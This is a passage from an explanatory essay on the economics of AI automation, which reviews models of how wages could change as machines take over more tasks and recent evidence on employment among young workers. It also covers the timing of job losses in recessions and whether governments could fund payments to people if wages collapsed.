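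Critics also ask who would buy the output if nobody earned wages, or where the money for more machines would come from. Edhan and Hellman (2026) study the second question in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*. While workers' savings still help pay for new machines, very fast automation can undermine itself by cutting the incomes those savings come from. The economy reaches what they call breakaway when the owners of machines save enough from their own income to pay for further automation, so a shortage of workers' savings would no longer stop it.

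Breakaway alone doesn't determine what happens to pay. In this model, more machine labour lowers workers' total income if it substitutes for them easily and raises it if it doesn't. Even close to full automation, average pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or rise while the number of those jobs shrinks. In that case, average wages wouldn't reflect most of the damage.

### Comparative advantage

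Some economists reply that people would always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything. The gains depend on how much of one thing each party gives up to make another.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals, while a person can write one report or cook five meals. In the time it takes to cook a meal, the machine could write a whole report, but the person could write only a fifth of one. The person should therefore cook, even though the machine cooks 20 times as fast.

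The human cook's pay depends on the cost of machine time. If an hour of it costs $1, a machine-cooked meal takes one cent of machine time, and nobody will pay the human cook more than five cents an hour. If machine time is so scarce that an hour costs $1,000, the cook can earn $50 an hour. Comparative advantage holds in both cases and guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but, as Barnett says, the wage can still be too low to buy food.

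This is also why pointing to the lump-of-labour fallacy doesn't refute Barnett. He can accept that the amount of work has no limit, because his claim is about what that work would pay.

### What work would pay after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) builds a general model around the price of machine time, which he measures in computing power. He assumes that a finite amount of computing can replicate any human work and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include hospitality, crafts and academic economics.

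In the long run, machines do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human. A person earns at most the cost of the computing needed to replace them. If the computing needed to replicate a lawyer's most demanding work costs $30 an hour, the lawyer can earn $30 an hour doing it. Supplementary jobs that stay entirely human pay less than the computing needed to do them would cost, since otherwise firms would automate them too. Wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

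How soon this happens depends on how much computing power there is. Restrepo puts the world's current peak capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18, so all the computers together would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain uses, there would be far too little capacity to replace billions of people, and wages could stay high for a long time. Many jobs probably take much less. Restrepo also cites an estimate of 10^54 operations per second for the very long run, at which point the contribution of all human brains combined would be negligible.

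He nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. He reasons that they could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce as they used to. In a competitive economy, no such move would increase total output, so their wages outside the zone must be at least what they could earn in it.

Restrepo admits that this argument fails for wages if production also needs scarce land or minerals, because people in the zone would have to outbid the machines for these resources. Total income from wages and land would still rise, but workers who own no land could be worse off. Restrepo and Barnett both expect machines to be able to do everything, so they disagree mostly about whether natural resources will stay scarce.

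The guarantee also has an unhelpful starting point, because Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computing at all. In *Discussion*, a published response to him, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They also object that some work is valuable because a human does it. For example, people watch football to see athletes struggle and win, and would not watch machines play for the same reasons.

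Korinek and Suh make a similar point about priests and judges, whom society might choose never to replace. They find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. But if most office workers applied to become priests, coaches and waiters, pay in those jobs would fall unless customers also spent far more on their services.

### Wages on the way to full automation

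In Korinek and Suh's model, wages could rise for many years and then fall sharply. The model ranks tasks by the amount of computing needed to automate them, and machines become able to do harder tasks each year. Doing much more of one task is of limited use without the others.

The next table works out a simple version in which all tasks are equally important, people and machines are equally productive at the tasks they can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. An elasticity below 1 means that producers cannot easily use more of one task to make up for less of another. A wage of 1 is what people would earn without machines. The machines' total working capacity is three times that of people in the middle column and nine times in the right-hand column.

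| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 3 times people's capacity | Wage with 9 times people's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At first automation helps workers, because machines do some tasks in abundance and make the tasks only people can do relatively scarce. But as those human tasks dwindle, more people crowd into each of them. Eventually some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and their wage drops to the cost of using a machine for the same work. If machines have three times people's capacity, this happens when they can do 75 per cent of tasks, and if they have nine times, it happens at 90 per cent. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

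The table also shows why Thompson and colleagues were right to question Restrepo's comparison. Workers never earn less than they would without machines, as he says, but someone used to a wage of 2.3 would lose more than half of it.

Whether the final collapse in wages comes depends on whether there is a limit to the difficulty of human tasks, which nobody can yet test. If there is, machines eventually pass it, and wages collapse however much people save. If some tasks are always harder than anything machines can do, and there are enough of them, wages can rise forever. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a scenario where full automation takes 20 years, and wages grow at first but collapse before it is complete. Korinek and Suh also simulate a five-year version, with much faster economic growth and the same collapse. In another scenario, AI quickly automates most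 cognitive work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages fall, then recover once capital has caught up.

Restrepo adds that the transition may be gradual or abrupt. If computing is scarce, firms automate each task gradually when it becomes worthwhile, and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful but the know-how is missing, a breakthrough can automate a task suddenly. Workers whose last scarce skill is automated this way take an immediate pay cut, while others earn large premiums until their own skills are automated.

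### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) expect much slower change because they think tasks are very hard to substitute for one another. They call the slowest tasks weak links. A firm that can write software instantly still has to decide what to build, get permission and install the equipment.

If machines took over a group of tasks that accounts for a share s of GDP and did them at no cost, output would grow by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2 per cent if σ is one half. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, automating cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise output by less than a fifth, even with infinitely productive machines.

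If people keep even a small share of essential tasks forever, workers do surprisingly well. Everything machines make becomes almost free, so nearly all spending goes on what people do, and the share of income going to owners of capital falls close to zero. If machines eventually do every task, that share rises to 100 per cent. When Jones and Tonetti project the historical pace of automation forward, growth is indistinguishable in the two cases for 75 years, so it would be hard to tell from ordinary economic statistics which one was coming. When they assume that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, full automation produces explosive growth before 2060.

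These projections call for some caution because the draft is preliminary and Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues more generally that large gains will not come until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how long that will take. People who believe in weak links expect a long delay, while many AI researchers expect the same systems to learn the remaining tasks soon after the others.

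Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, show how weak links could disappear. In their model, work produces data that trains machines to do that work. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, more effort goes into the ones that machines do badly, which generates the data needed to automate them. Wages rise at first and then stagnate. People's share of tasks shrinks slowly, however, so the last part of the transition could take a very long time. Permanent weak links protect workers in Jones and Tonetti's model only because it assumes that machines can't learn those tasks from any amount of experience.

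*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) is more optimistic about the near future. Autor and Kausik estimate that further automation would raise average wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, while lowering labour's share of income. They attribute about 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. Their result assumes competitive markets, and its size depends on the units in which they measure capital, so the exact figures deserve little weight. It also applies only to the next step in automation from current levels. In the same model, the wage is zero when labour's share reaches zero, so at some point further automation must lower wages.

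*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) finds that better AI raises wages unless it substitutes for labour much more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates come from earlier machines, which needed people to work with them, so forecasts of AI's effects based on these estimates have the same problem as forecasts based on the historical record.

### How close is full automation in late 2026?

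AI systems can already do some tasks that take skilled people days, but a job usually requires every part to be done well enough to use. Farboodi and colleagues cite research showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a human engineer would need, has grown exponentially since 2019. Many other jobs depend on know-how that nobody has written down. Companies are trying to capture it by collecting data in workplaces and building simulated offices where AI can train.

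Rapid progress on software does not show how soon the remaining weak links will be automated, because a report that is 80 per cent right still needs someone who can find the wrong 20 per cent. Jones and Tonetti think that for at least several decades people will probably keep doing some tasks, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a building under renovation or running a kindergarten class. They offer this as an intuition.

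Forecasts of AI's progress and its economic effects differ by decades. Hinton, whose earlier prediction about radiologists was wrong, estimated in May 2023 that AGI might arrive within 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043). Korinek and Suh based their two scenarios of full automation on that range. A US Senate report warned in 2025 that nearly 100 million American jobs might disappear within a decade. Coey notes that AI researchers and chief executives expect large effects on growth within decades or even years, while economists' papers suggest that output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100. These forecasts cover different things (AGI, job losses and economic growth), and AI could become able to do most jobs long before the effect appeared in growth.

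Even when a machine can do a job, a person may do it more cheaply. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for some visual tasks computers could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Automating the work of roofers, nurses and many others would also require capable robots as well as capable software. If AI could do office work long before robots could do physical work, the economy would resemble Korinek and Suh's scenario of a sudden burst of automation with a long tail of harder tasks. Office workers would then compete for manual jobs, and wages in those jobs could fall years before machines could do them.

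## What has AI done to employment so far?

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the United States had low unemployment and very little job growth. Rainey reported that payrolls fell by 6,000 between October and November 2026, although analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent, down from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of 4.6 per cent a year earlier, but the labour force had shrunk by about a million people over that year.

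The smaller labour force accounts for the whole fall in the unemployment rate. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025), 163.7 million Americans had jobs in November 2025, and 7.8 million were unemployed. A year later about as many had jobs, but only 6.8 million were unemployed. If a million more people had still been looking for work, the rate would have stayed at about 4.6 per cent.

These changes are small compared with the errors in the surveys. The payroll survey can't reliably detect a monthly change of less than about 122,000 jobs, so a loss of 6,000 could easily have been a modest gain. The fall in the labour force is close to the smallest yearly change the household survey can detect, and part of the fall may also be a statistical revision. The share of adults in the labour force fell from 62.5 per cent in November 2025 to 61.9 per cent in October 2026, but the Bureau of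 Labor Statistics, which updates its population estimates each January, found little net change after that month.

Economists disagree about what the November figures mean. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thinks employers can't add many jobs because nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Andrew Husby of the bank BNP Paribas expects job growth to stay slow while productivity accounts for more of the growth in output. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union describes a "low hire, low fire" economy. People with jobs are fairly safe in such an economy, but newcomers struggle to find work, and the unemployment rate may hardly move.

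AI could be one reason for weak hiring, but there are several others. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology firms were cutting back after the pandemic, and a change in American tax law in 2022 made software development more expensive. Remote work may have made employers less willing to take on beginners. Professional and business services added 269,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, so office work as a whole has not collapsed. Researchers can't separate these causes using national totals, so they compare workers whose tasks AI can do with those whose tasks it can't.

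### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known comparison, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of each occupation's tasks that other researchers produced with the language model GPT-4.

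There were no mass job losses in the sample. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment rose by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 per cent. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell in the more exposed occupations (the top two fifths). For every 100 people that age they employed in November 2022, these occupations employed 89 in June 2026, while the less exposed ones employed 110. That is a gap of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

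This gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, as German factories did when they introduced robots. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Base pay hardly changed, though the records don't include bonuses or shares.

The type of AI use also matters. The AI company Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether people hand a task over or work on it with the model. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher. This association weakened steadily with age. Employment of the most exposed young workers also fell most in the states where people use Claude most.

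Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap. It remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates made almost no difference, partly because the most rate-sensitive work, such as construction, is little exposed to AI. Adjusting for remote work made only a small difference. However, Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work explained much of the pattern.

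Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 per cent relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 per cent once Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. This adjustment removes part of AI's real effect if AI replaces the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. The smaller figure is closer to the truth if graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

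The decline also began before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It peaked in mid-2020, was back at its old level by November 2022, and then fell by about another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably argue that a correction after a boom should have stopped at the old level, but their argument doesn't rule out another long-term change starting at about the same time.

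The largest doubt is whether ADP's clients represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 per cent in the ADP data, but only 2 per cent in a large Census Bureau survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. The finding is therefore fairly convincing for office industries, but it doesn't justify applying the 19 per cent figure to all young Americans. ADP's clients also tend to be large, so the sample may miss young people who found work at new companies.

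*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked at June, July and August 2026, when a new class was entering the labour market. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change this result.

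Both studies could be right. If a graduate fails to find work as a programmer and becomes a sales assistant, she counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data, but the ADP data show one fewer programmer. But other occupations have not absorbed everyone, since total employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample fell by about 2 per cent, while it grew in every older age group.

### Danish and French workplaces that use AI

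Comparing occupations can't show whether the employers that stopped hiring were the ones using AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) could check this in Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours, then compared people and workplaces that used AI chatbots with similar ones that did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

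Chatbots had changed people's work a good deal. In workplaces that encouraged their use and provided tools and training, 93 per cent of workers had tried them, and 19 per cent said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks. About 17 per cent of users in workplaces with some such initiative had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere.

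Two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in average earnings or hours in Denmark, and could rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent in either direction. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, which is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline.

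But this comparison can miss job losses, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out for studies of this type. The lost jobs may be at competitors that don't use AI, as with French manufacturers and robots. Employers might also hire fewer beginners because they expect to use AI later. And the Danish records stop in December 2024, when people mostly used AI to answer questions and draft text, so they provide little evidence about the agents that now complete long tasks alone.

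*Generative AI*, a paper by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, reports a similar pattern in France. Since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but fewer contracts have ended. Total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms.

### Anthropic's economist and its chief executive

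Even within Anthropic, leaders disagree about AI and jobs. Chief executive Dario Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. In July 2026, head of economics Peter McCrory wrote that he didn't see a significant impact of AI on the American labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the two positions.

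McCrory pointed out that unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June, that there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and that employment among people of prime working age was close to its highest level in decades. Workers were also changing occupations no faster than before, according to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026).

McCrory's most useful evidence compares occupations. In March, *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) introduced a measure of exposure to AI that combines what language models could do in theory with what people use them for, and gives more weight to automated uses. Using newer official data, McCrory found that unemployment among workers who do many of the tasks people use Claude to automate had not risen relative to unemployment among other workers.

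He attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. No occupation in the Labor Department's database has all its tasks done by Claude, and people with more expertise get better results from it and recover better from its mistakes. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists despite Hinton's forecast, which fits this explanation. American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, but radiologists also have to weigh patients' histories and take responsibility for reports.

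McCrory's comparison would probably miss the problem that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. American statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who wants to be a programmer but has only worked as a waiter counts as an unemployed waiter, and the 778,000 jobseekers in October 2026 who had never worked are not assigned to any occupation. Unemployment among programmers could therefore stay low even if firms stopped hiring new ones.

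Amodei has changed his emphasis several times. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, people would do the remaining 10 per cent and produce about ten times as much. In June he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), published that month, also discusses AI as a general substitute for human labour.

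The two men's forecasts don't strictly conflict, because McCrory expects no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI before July 2027, while Amodei's five years run until May 2030. But for unemployment to reach even 10 per cent by then, the number of unemployed Americans would have to rise by about 10 million, or roughly 250,000 every month from now on. McCrory's evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI is already replacing office workers on a large scale. It is a much weaker guide to 2029, when AI may be able to do far more.

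### Why job losses can appear before new jobs

AI can cut jobs at existing firms before it creates them at new ones. A software company already has customers sending support requests, so it needs fewer staff as soon as AI can answer them well. A founder can use the same AI to write a new program in days, but still has to fix its faults, find customers and build up sales before hiring anyone. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, argue that payroll statistics therefore record lost work sooner than new work.

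They tested this on the spread of computers. By 1982, in industries one standard deviation more exposed to automation, employment at firms founded before 1977 had fallen behind by about 5 per cent of the industry's 1978 workforce. Newer firms had made up less than 1 point of this. By 1998 the older firms were 9 points behind, and the newer ones had made up 6. The early losses are well established, but the margins of error for 1998 are larger than the estimates, so the evidence for a later recovery is only suggestive.

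Esposito and Zhang also built a model in which AI makes existing work cheaper and new products easier to start. If AI's efficiency jumps by 50 per cent overnight, paid hours fall by 4.6 per cent at once and take about three years to recover. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, which is closer to the actual pace of adoption, hours never fall by more than about 0.2 per cent, which would be too small a dip to show up in national statistics.

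The records so far rule out the sudden version of the model. Up to March 2026, industries more exposed to language models did not have significantly larger job losses at established workplaces or larger job gains at new ones. The gradual version predicts this result, but Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that payrolls would look the same if AI had no effect.

Early payroll figures could overstate the jobs lost to AI. Founders often work alone or use contractors at first, and neither appears in payroll statistics. If new work took one to three years to show up there, a true dip of 0.2 per cent would look like one of 0.6 to 1.0 per cent. The number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million. Many of these businesses are part-time, and nobody knows how many exist because of AI.

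The recovery in the model depends on AI improving only once and on the new products still needing people to make and sell them. If a large improvement arrived every year, more jobs could be lost before new firms had replaced the earlier ones. The recovery might not come at all if AI could also do the work at the new firms.

### Why firms might wait for a recession

Employers may also put off job cuts until business is bad. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, studied several decades of American data and found that automation eliminates few jobs while the economy is healthy and many more when it slows (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

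Briggs first looked at routine jobs, such as clerk, secretary, machine operator and mechanic. Their share of employment held steady while the economy was growing, but fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never recovered. One likely reason is that a firm that could manage with fewer clerks has little cause to dismiss any while orders are coming in. When orders fall, it has to cut costs, and it doesn't need to rehire the clerks afterwards.

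He then examined 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. For every percentage point that the national unemployment rate rose, employment in these occupations fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years. In an occupation of 100,000 people, a recession that raised unemployment by 3 points would therefore eliminate about 12,000 additional jobs. Cheaper electricity and automatic telephone exchanges likewise reduced employment most where the Depression was worst.

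Briggs chose the 25 occupations from those that technology had already disrupted, so they are not a random sample. Some of them might have suffered badly in recessions even without new machines, as factory work usually does. The stepwise falls in routine employment are more persuasive evidence, since ordinary recession losses should reverse when the economy recovers.

Goldman forecasts that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers during the transition, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 per cent. Briggs had earlier put the 9 per cent at about 15 million Americans over a decade. The forecast assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15 per cent. In August 2025 the bank made the same assumption but expected only 6 to 7 per cent of workers to be displaced, within a range of 3 to 14 per cent, so the exact number deserves little confidence. Briggs expected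 many of the displaced workers to move to other jobs, so the forecast doesn't imply 9 per cent unemployment.

If Briggs is right that employers usually replace people during recessions, steady employment since 2022 is only weak evidence that AI's effect will be small, because the United States has not had a recession since ChatGPT appeared.

### How to tell a slow start from a small effect

National employment in 2026 would look much the same whether AI's effect was starting slowly or was simply small. More detailed evidence over the next few years could separate the two:

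| What to watch | If the effect is starting slowly | If the effect is small |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed occupations | The gap widens, reaches older workers and appears clearly in national surveys | The gap stops growing, or closes when hiring recovers |
| Workplaces that use AI agents | They employ fewer people than similar workplaces, or take business from them | They still look like similar workplaces, and so do their competitors |
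| The next recession | Exposed occupations lose more jobs than others and don't regain them | Exposed occupations fall and recover with the rest |

There is already a faint warning sign for the first row. In the ADP data, people aged 26 to 30 also did somewhat worse in occupations where AI use is mostly automation, though the effect was less than half as large as for people aged 22 to 25. A new round of the Danish survey would probably be the quickest way to answer the question in the second row, because it would cover agents as well as chatbots.

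About 45 per cent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures that Esposito and Zhang cite, but only 24 per cent of businesses with employees used AI in October. If most businesses came to rely on AI and employment in exposed occupations still grew as fast as in others, it would be much more likely that AI's effect on employment is small.

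A small total effect on employment could also result from large losses offset by equally large gains. To check, statisticians would need to follow new businesses from their first sale until they hire their first employee. They would need to count both the paid hours these businesses create and the hours that established firms save, and to follow the people who lost work.

The next recession will be the hardest test, but its results will be easy to misread because clerks and secretaries also lost jobs in recessions before language models existed. Researchers will have to check whether occupations exposed to AI do worse than they did in those recessions, then wait a few years to see whether the jobs come back.

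## How would people live if wages collapsed?

If machines did every job cheaply enough, employers might pay people less than it costs to live. Anyone who recommends full automation therefore has to explain what people would live on. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that wages would probably collapse but are confident that most people would become far richer, because people also receive pensions, benefits, dividends and rent.

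### The argument of "Life after work"

Barnett and colleagues first compare adults after full automation with children in the past. On traditional farms, children as young as five worked because their families could not afford to keep them idle. Machines then made food and clothing cheaper, families managed without their children's earnings, and countries built schools and outlawed most child labour. Barnett and colleagues suggest that future laws might treat all human labour as unnecessary or even inhumane.

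This comparison leaves out who supported the children. They could stop working because their parents earned more, and parents usually share what they have. If adults' wages collapsed too, somebody else would have to provide the support that parents did.

Barnett and colleagues expect governments to provide most of the support people would need if wages collapsed. Public social spending, which includes pensions, health care and unemployment benefits, has risen in developed countries from less than 10 per cent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent now. As countries have grown richer, they have spent more on people who can't easily work, and full automation would make countries much richer still.

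Qatar is their example of a population that already lives on others' work. By their figures, migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce, but only citizens can receive most welfare benefits. Citizens have a minimum pension of over $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. After full automation, robots would do the work that migrants do in Qatar, and everyone could live like a Qatari citizen.

Qatar shows that people can live well on income they haven't worked for. But much of the country's wealth comes from state-owned natural gas, and migrant workers have no right to a share of it. Qatar's example is therefore reassuring about automation only for people who would have a legal claim on what the machines produce.

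### Could every American adult receive $150,000 a year?

Barnett and colleagues calculate that if American GDP rose tenfold and tax revenue kept pace, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), a forecast by the Congressional Budget Office, provides the figures needed to check this. It puts federal revenue for fiscal 2026 at $5.6 trillion, or 17.5 per cent of GDP, so GDP is about $32 trillion. The official employment statistics count 276 million people aged 16 and over, which is close enough to the number of adults.

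A tenfold rise would bring GDP to $320 trillion and federal revenue to $56 trillion. Paying every adult $150,000 would cost $41 trillion, leaving $15 trillion, about two and a half times what the government now spends on everything except Social Security, the public pension. So the arithmetic is right. The payment would be only about 13 per cent of output per adult.

The assumption that revenue keeps pace is weak, because most federal revenue comes from the wages that are supposed to collapse. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, estimate that labour supplies about three quarters of it, through payroll taxes and roughly four fifths of income tax. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) shows that withheld taxes, which employers mostly deduct from pay, made up two thirds of receipts in the first seven months of the fiscal year.

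The next table shows what the government could pay each adult if GDP rose tenfold, wages fell to almost nothing and tax rates stayed the same. It assumes that the government balances its budget and keeps all other spending except Social Security at today's level.

| What happens to tax revenue | Federal revenue | Available per adult |
|---|---|---|
| All of it grows tenfold | $56 trillion | $182,000 |
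| Taxes on labour disappear, and taxes on capital grow as fast as capital income | $30 trillion | $88,000 |
| Taxes on labour disappear, and all other taxes grow tenfold | $16 trillion | $36,000 |

The middle row is more generous than the bottom one because capital income would grow faster than GDP. If owners of capital now receive 40 per cent of national income and would then receive nearly all of it, their income would rise 25-fold.

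Congress could make up the difference by raising taxes on capital. To collect as much as in the top row, it would need an average tax of 17.5 per cent on all income, well below the rate that Acemoglu and his colleagues estimate American labour pays now. An economy ten times as large could afford the payments. But the government would still have to collect the money from owners who could move their capital abroad or lobby against the tax, and recent experience isn't encouraging. According to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), corporate income tax receipts fell by 24 per cent in the first nine months of the fiscal year, while total receipts rose.

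The result also depends on how much GDP has grown by the time wages collapse. Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold rise very conservative, because firms could expand an AI workforce quickly once it had replaced people. But machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers can destroy jobs while adding little output. If GDP had only doubled, each adult would get less than $1,000 under the assumptions in the middle row.

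Tax revenue can fall behind output well before full automation. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled a moderate advance in automation in the European Union, where governments also tax labour more heavily than capital. Output grows by 12 per cent in their model, but tax receipts grow more slowly, so the budget improves only if public services shrink as a share of the economy. Deficits rise by nearly 1 per cent of GDP if services such as health care and education grow as fast as people want, and fall by 1.5 per cent of GDP if governments keep them at their present level.

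Not everyone expects the tax base to erode. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, advises governments not to redesign their taxes on the assumption that labour income will decline. CBO projects that payroll taxes will bring in 5.7 per cent of GDP in 2036, the same share as in 2026. The forecast is sensible if AI remains a tool that people use, but it does not help governments plan for full automation.

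### Would governments still share the wealth?

Barnett and colleagues argue that the rich could not stop redistribution, because they have only modest influence on politics. They cite research finding that campaign spending has little effect on votes. They also point out that most rich countries tax high incomes at higher rates and spend heavily on programmes for the poor and middle class. They argue that the wealthy would have abolished these programmes long ago if they controlled policy.

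This is good evidence about a world in which governments need workers, but it doesn't show whether redistribution happens because the rich have little influence or because workers have had enough power to resist them. Governments have depended on ordinary people to pay taxes, fight wars and keep the economy running. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht describes a "thin veneer" view of society, in which democracy and welfare exist because people could otherwise withhold their work.

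Strikes are only part of this power. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* warns that AI could also strengthen surveillance and give governments control of autonomous weapons. Rulers have always needed soldiers willing to crush protests, and some soldiers refuse. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought whom Qureshi interviewed, thinks an elite could gain extreme power without a coup, while elections and courts remained but no longer restrained anyone.

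Pensioners are a good counterexample to the thin-veneer view. They can't strike, yet Social Security will cost $1.7 trillion in 2026, more than a fifth of federal spending. They vote, and younger people expect to be old one day. But their government still depends on workers, so their success doesn't prove that votes alone would be enough.

Full automation might make redistribution easier. Trammell, an economist who studies AI and growth, points out that governments now tolerate some inequality because high taxes can discourage productive people from working. Higher taxes would not make robots work less, although their owners might build fewer of them. Employers would also lose one reason to oppose generous benefits, since they would no longer need people to accept low-paid jobs.

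Countries that live on oil are the nearest thing to a test, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing many workers. *When Capital Buys Intelligence* contrasts Equatorial Guinea, where little of the oil money reaches the population, with Norway, which spends its oil wealth on public services. When they found oil, Norway was a stable democracy and Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship. Two countries are weak evidence, and both still needed workers and soldiers, but the contrast suggests that people are more likely to share in a windfall if they have political power before it arrives. This is a reason to establish people's claims on the machines' output before full automation.

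### People and countries without capital

Barnett and colleagues think even a small amount of capital would probably fund a comfortable retirement, because full automation would make capital so productive. They admit that people with next to nothing might live "dreary lives" or even starve, but think this is unlikely in rich democracies.

Many people own next to nothing. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, cite a 2019 survey in which 47 per cent of American families had no money in shares, even through a pension fund. Another 15 per cent owned shares directly, but their typical holding was about $25,000. If that holding rose tenfold in value and returned 6 per cent, it would provide $15,000 a year. The median family's total wealth, which usually includes its home, would replace its income for about two years.

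The problem is worse for countries that buy their AI from abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like Britain whose firms pay foreign owners a licence fee for AI worth about an eighth of national output. In the model, these owners invest in the country's machines and companies, and foreigners eventually own about 70 per cent of its capital. If the fee rises as automation spreads, they end up owning almost all of it.

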